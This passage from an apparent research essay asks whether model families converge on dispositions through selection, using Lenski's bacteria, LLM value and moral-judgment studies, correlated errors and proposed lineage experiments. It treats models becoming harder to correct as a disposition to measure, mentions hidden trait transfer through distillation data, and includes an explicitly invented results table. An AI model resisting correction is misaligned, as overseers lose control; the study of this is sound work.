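Among open families, Qwen comes close to having enough releases for the sign test. Its six numbered releases (the first Qwen, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5) give five steps, one fewer than the test needs. Researchers would also have to choose models of comparable size and establish whether each version descends from the one before. Closed families such as Claude have enough releases, but only Anthropic, which has promised to keep the old weights, could run the test on all of them.

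Experimental lineages are the most practical alternative. Gilestro trained three lineages for six generations without selecting among them, which gives 18 separate steps. With that many steps, a t-test can detect an average step of about 0.7 standard deviations four times out of five. A researcher who kept the weights of such lineages could still measure their dispositions.

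## Convergence across separately developed model families

A single family of models rarely has enough releases to show that a disposition is moving in one direction, but several families together might. If eight unconnected families have all become harder to correct, the sign test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. Biologists treat the same change in separate lineages as some of their best evidence for selection. The argument works only if the families are independent, but AI companies share training text and methods, and sometimes train on one another's outputs.

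### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best-known example is an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, six from each of two strains that differed only in a neutral marker. As Lenski (2017) describes in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, his group moves 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium every day, where the cells multiply about a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. The populations never mix, so a mutation that arises in one cannot spread to another. The group also freezes samples, so it can compare any later population with the ancestor.

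After 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor, and two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent. Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues (2016) sequenced 264 genomes from the twelve populations for *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment*. In lineages with ordinary mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that changed a protein fell in 2 per cent of the protein-coding genes. Some of that concentration would appear by chance, because the researchers picked out those genes for having many mutations. But chance would hardly explain the pattern in the gene *nadR*. *Core Genes Evolve Rapidly in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* reports that changes to its protein became fixed in 11 of the 12 populations.

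Lenski's main argument against attributing the convergence to more frequent copying errors in some genes is that two populations very rarely had exactly the same mutation. An error-prone spot in the DNA would keep producing the same change of letter, whereas selection can favour any of the many changes that alter a gene's function in a useful way. Error-prone genes would also collect synonymous changes, yet dN/dS was above 10 in the first 500 generations and stayed above 2 afterwards. In *The landscape of transcriptional and translational changes over 22 years*, populations with few mutations in common also had remarkably similar gene expression, the amount of product a cell makes from each gene.

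Selection does not always produce convergence. In Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, one of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which was in every flask, after about 31,000 generations. None of the others had done so after 66,000, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. The ability required a rare DNA rearrangement and worked well only in combination with other mutations. Similarly, a disposition that became common in only one model family could still have spread through selection.

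Researchers can judge how much repeated change is surprising by comparing the traits of interest with others. *Discovery of positive and purifying selection in metagenomic time series* describes such a comparison for Lenski's bacteria, between the 50 genes with the most parallel change and 1,000 random sets of 50 genes, adjusted for gene length. For AI models, the comparison could use trivial habits, such as a favourite number, instead of random genes. If each of eight families independently changed 30 per cent of its habits between two generations, only about one habit in a hundred would change in six or more families. If ten in a hundred did, something the families share would be changing traits that nobody selects for, and a disposition that changed in six families would be much less surprising.

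### Parallel change from biased mutation

Mutation alone can also produce parallel change. *An extreme mutational hotspot in nlpD depends on transcriptional induction of rpoS* describes bacteria that sometimes form chains of cells when they grow in undisturbed broth. Chain-forming cells arose in 139 of 153 separate cultures, and in 137 of those the cause was the same one-letter DNA change at the same position in one gene. The repeated change reveals a mutational hotspot, a site that mutates unusually often, but somebody who knew only that 137 cultures had acquired the same trait might well infer strong selection for it.

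Less extreme mutational biases affect evolution more widely. The letters of DNA fall into two chemical classes. A transition replaces a letter with the other one in its class, and a transversion replaces it with either of the two in the other class. There are twice as many possible transversions, but transitions occur at a higher rate. Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, collected protein changes that had occurred repeatedly in nature or the laboratory and were probably adaptive. Transitions were much more common among them than they would be if mutation had no influence on which adaptive changes occur. *Transition bias influences the evolution of antibiotic resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* extends the finding to drug-resistant tuberculosis, where selection is certainly strong.

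Selection and biased mutation often act together, since either can narrow the range of changes that succeed. *Towards evolutionary predictions* explains that, in theory, mutation bias is the only cause of parallel evolution when there is no selection. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* warns that biologists often call a mutation adaptive without rigorous evidence. This weakens the evidence on adaptive changes, because any neutral changes included by mistake will show the bias whether or not it affects adaptation.

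Directed variation in AI models corresponds to biased mutation in organisms. The distinction between changes to the same gene and changes to the same DNA letters suggests a way to check for copying between model families. If two families have both become more deferential and use the same stock phrases in the same situations, copying or shared text is the likely cause. If they defer equally often but in different words and on different topics, copying is less likely. Training on similar human ratings could also produce deference in different words, so evidence against copying would not establish selection.

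### Values of 106 language models

The closest thing to Lenski's result for AI dispositions is a September 2026 study by Keqing Zhang and colleagues, *Do LLMs Have Values?* They gave 106 models (23 closed and 83 open) 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people. They asked each question in 625 background situations, which combined five levels of pressure on each of four themes, such as economic hardship and social hierarchy, for a total of 151,250 queries per model. They then converted the answers into scores on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, including tradition, security and stimulation (a taste for novelty and excitement).

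The models' scores clustered at the edge of the human range or outside it. The two most different countries in the survey were 0.484 apart, on a measure that combines the difference in average scores with the difference in spread. Most models were further than that from even the most similar country. Differences in average scores accounted for about 92 per cent of the gap. Many models also varied less across their own answers than people within any country varied from one another. Zhang and colleagues call this "value crystallization" and describe it as a direct result of current alignment practices, the training that makes models helpful and safe.

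The models cluster less tightly than described above. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51 from the average human, compared with a typical distance of 0.53 for people. But ByteDance's Doubao was at 0.54 and two of the Hunyuan models were at 0.41 and 0.51, about as close to the average as a typical person. Zhang and colleagues also sorted people into five types and matched each model to the nearest one. Of the 12 closed models they list, 9 were nearest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5 per cent of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Six of those nine are from OpenAI. By company, the models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot match that type, those from Google and ByteDance do not, and Anthropic's two models are split. Only one of the ten open models listed matches it.

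#### Trajectories of GPT, Qwen and Llama

If selection had pulled these families towards one set of values, each new generation should be closer to it. Zhang and colleagues report that each family's answers became more concentrated over time. They also give each model's distance from the centre of the human data on a two-dimensional map of the ten values. The table lists these distances by generation, with models of similar size in each row.

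| Family | Successive generations | Distance from the human centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, full-size models | 4o, 4.1, 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 5.3, 4.8, 3.9, 6.7, 4.8 |
| Qwen, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 | 5.4, 7.1, 4.1, 5.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 | 6.1, 3.1, 6.4, 3.9 |
| Llama, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 1, 2, 3, 3.1 | 2.9, 4.0, 2.3, 1.7 |

Of the 13 steps, 5 go away from the human centre and 8 go towards it. The two sizes of Qwen moved in opposite directions at every step, although one company trained both. GPT-2, from 2019, was as far from the centre as GPT-5.2. Maps of this kind distort long distances, but the original ten scores show a similar pattern for OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5, 4o, 4.1 and 5 were 1.08, 0.95, 1.03 and 0.97 from the average human, and the spreads of their answers were 0.099, 0.116, 0.080 and 0.150. The GPT family therefore did not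 steadily become more concentrated either, at least after GPT-3.5.

#### Base and instruction-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that the developers had tuned to follow instructions. This is the best available test of the claim about alignment, because each pair starts from the same weights. Their tables contain 24 such pairs, 18 from Qwen and 6 from Llama. Tuning moved 13 models away from the human centre and 11 towards it, which is close to the even split expected by chance. The average distance from the centre rose only from 3.9 to 4.5. The standard deviation of the distances rose from 1.9 to 2.5, so in this respect the tuned models were less alike than the untuned ones.

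| Tuning of | Moved away | Moved towards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen models | 9 | 9 |
| Llama models | 4 | 2 |

Some of the changes were large, and the largest took Qwen3-0.6B from 2.4 to 10.6. Tuning clearly changes a model's values, but these pairs do not show that it moves different models toward the same values. It may still make each model's own answers more uniform, as Zhang and colleagues' maps suggest, but convergence means that different models become more like one another.

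Zhang and colleagues give more than one cause for the clustering. Besides alignment practices, they mention the combined effect of the original training text and human feedback. Later they call the clustering a by-product of compression, arguing that a model has to summarise far more text than it can memorise. Compression should have more effect on larger models trained on similar data. Among the Qwen3 base models, though, the distance from the human centre was 1.3 at 1.7 billion parameters, 5.6 at 8 billion and 3.9 at 14 billion. Shared training text fits the results at least as well, since base models were already far from the human centre before any tuning.

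The measurement may also contribute to the gap. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each survey question bears on, and four of them are also among the models compared. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, which is odd because Schwartz's scheme has a separate value, benevolence, for concern with people close to oneself. The same labels applied to the human answers, so mistakes like this would not create a gap by themselves, but they make its meaning uncertain. The instructions also matter. When Zhang and colleagues told the base version of Qwen1.5-7B to think step by step, its distance fell from 7.1 to 2.1, a bigger change than any between generations in the table of trajectories.

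The study also has no information on which candidate models the companies rejected, so it is evidence that model families have something in common but not that anyone selected for it.

#### Moral judgments across six companies

An earlier study found a more consistent direction. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. He compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. Larger and newer models were further from the human average, and they differed from it in the same way, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty.

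Kirgis says in one place that this holds for all the major companies and in another that it holds for almost all. The difference matters because there are only six families. A sign test would give a p-value of 0.03 if all six had moved the same way, but 0.22 if only five had. DeepSeek and xAI each have only two models in the sample, so each contributes a single comparison. The companies also stayed distinct, and OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 formed their own cluster. Kirgis thinks this fits the idea that each company's later training shapes its models' morals, but he makes no claim about causes.

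### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can be useful evidence of hidden connections between models. Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, but there are usually several ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

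| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8 on Hugging Face. These effects are small compared with the gap between the observed agreement and the agreement expected from guessing, so models from different companies also show most of this agreement. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, two models from different companies agreed on about 60 per cent of their shared errors if both had average accuracy, and about 74 per cent if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

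Some of this agreement does not reflect a connection between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and errors in the answer key would make good models appear wrong on the same questions. But Goel and colleagues, whose work Kim and colleagues summarise, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that on creative tasks, language models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do. Spiro cites his own companion study, in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions and their errors had a correlation of 0.77. The models erred on much the same topics as people had before ChatGPT existed, so he argues that the models inherited the errors from human writing.

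### Causes that imitate selection

Shared training text is the most general of these causes. If several companies train on much the same web pages, a disposition common in those pages will enter all their models, and a change in the text can shift the dispositions of every family at once. Since late 2022, for example, the web has contained growing amounts of chatbot writing, including refusals and apologies. A company's models could pick up some of a competitor's manner from this text without the company intending it.

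Two model families with a common ancestor can look as if they have converged when neither has changed. Two companies that build on the same open model may both release models that resist correction because the original did. Lenski can rule this out by thawing the ancestor of his bacteria, and researchers can do the same for AI models by testing the ancestor, but they often don't know which model that is. On Helm, a Google model called text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both got the same 3,100 or so questions wrong, about 22 per cent of the total. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of these, or all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. By comparison, two Llama models with a known connection agreed on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

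Distillation can pass on a disposition without any shared weights, most obviously when the teacher's answers display it. A disposition may also transfer through data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on number sequences written by a teacher that preferred owls became fonder of owls, even though the sequences contained no reference to them. This second kind of transfer depended on teacher and student having the same base model, or very similar ones, so it is most likely within a family or among descendants of one open model.

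In Liu and colleagues' distillation experiments, the political leaning that passed through ordinary tasks was about as small as the differences between seeds, so it would be hard to see in one pair of models. It could still matter if many companies trained on the same teacher, because every student would lean slightly in the same direction and averaging across families would not remove the lean.

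Shared training methods have a similar effect, because companies that hire similar raters and give them similar instructions will push their models towards similar answers. Techniques also spread through publications and staff who change jobs, so even Spiro's fourteen architectural features that separate groups reinvented may not be fully independent.

Developers often use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially large for models from the judge's own company. A developer who keeps the candidate with the best grade is therefore partly selecting for resemblance to the judge. If two companies use the same judge, their models may converge on its dispositions, including ones that neither company measures.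 This is indirect selection, but because the same judge acts on both families, they do not provide independent evidence for it.

### The effective number of families

All these connections reduce the amount of evidence that a set of families provides. The earlier formula for correlated dispositions works for families too. If the changes in n families have an average correlation r, the effective number of families is

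m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

For eight families with a correlation of r = 0.5, the effective number is 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 8/4.5, or about 1.8. It cannot exceed 1/r, however many families the researcher adds.

| Correlation between families | Effective number for 8 families | Limit for any number of families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | None |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

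The formula applies to averages, so the sign test needs a separate calculation. A correlation of 0.5 arises when each family's change is the sum of a shared part and a family-specific part of equal variance. Suppose both parts are normally distributed around zero. All eight changes are positive only if every family-specific part is larger than the negative of the shared part. These nine values are independent draws from the same distribution, so the chance that the negative of the shared part is the smallest is 1/9. The chance that all eight changes are negative is also 1/9. Without any selection, all eight families will therefore move the same way 2/9 of the time, or about 22 per cent, so the p-value of 0.008 is too small by a factor of nearly 30.

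The test should use the correlation that would exist without selection. A researcher who estimated it from the dispositions under test would count any shared selection as background and could never detect it. Trivial habits are a better source, provided that shared training shifts them about as much as it shifts the dispositions. Kim and colleagues' figures give a very rough idea of the correlation's size. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement on wrong answers is about 0.40 on Helm and 0.34 on Hugging Face. With correlations of that size, eight families would count as between 2.1 and 2.4 independent ones. However, these figures describe knowledge at one point in time, and changes in dispositions could be more or less closely correlated. At the correlation that Spiro reports for forecasting errors, three models from three companies would count as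 about 1.2 independent models.

### Crossing training data with selection criteria

Lenski's populations mutated independently in the same environment. To show that selection caused convergence among AI models, researchers need families that share selection criteria but not training data, and others that share training data but not selection criteria. The first group should converge if selection is the cause, and the second if the data are.

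| | Shared selection criteria | Separate selection criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared training data | Different sizes of one generation of Qwen | Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, which two organisations trained on the same public collection of text, the Pile |
| Separate training data | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose developers compete on the same public benchmarks | BLOOM, from an open research collaboration, and a commercial model such as Doubao |

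None of these examples fits its cell perfectly. The developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma all use text from the public web, so their data are only partly separate. BLOOM's training text also includes web pages, and neither BLOOM nor Doubao has a long series of comparable releases. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT share their data, but they are base models, and nobody appears to have selected them for how they interact with users. The many models fine-tuned from a single open model might fit that cell better. Some users keep the best coder and others keep the best storyteller, and a researcher could sort the models by their stated purpose. The researcher would still need records of descent and of rejected candidates, which public sources mostly lack.

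Researchers could fill all four cells properly with small models of their own. They would divide a body of text into two parts, A and B, with no documents in common, and start half the lineages on each. Within each half, they would keep the best coder in some lineages and the testers' favourite in others. The table shows invented changes in acceptance of correction, in percentage points, after five generations.

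| | Keep the best coder | Keep the testers' favourite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text A | −12 | −4 |
| Text B | −10 | −2 |

Lineages with the same criterion but different text ended 2 points apart, while lineages with the same text but different criteria ended 8 points apart. With ten lineages in each cell and the standard deviation of 6.7 points from the earlier control lineages, each difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the effect of the criterion is nearly four standard errors and the effect of the text is less than one. Acceptance of correction also fell by an average of 7 points across all four cells. Either shared training methods or a selection pressure common to both criteria could explain that fall. A fifth group, with survivors picked at random, would distinguish between these explanations.

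With eight siblings per generation, the four cells alone would take 1,600 training runs. Training four siblings instead would halve that number, but selection would be less intense and harder to detect.
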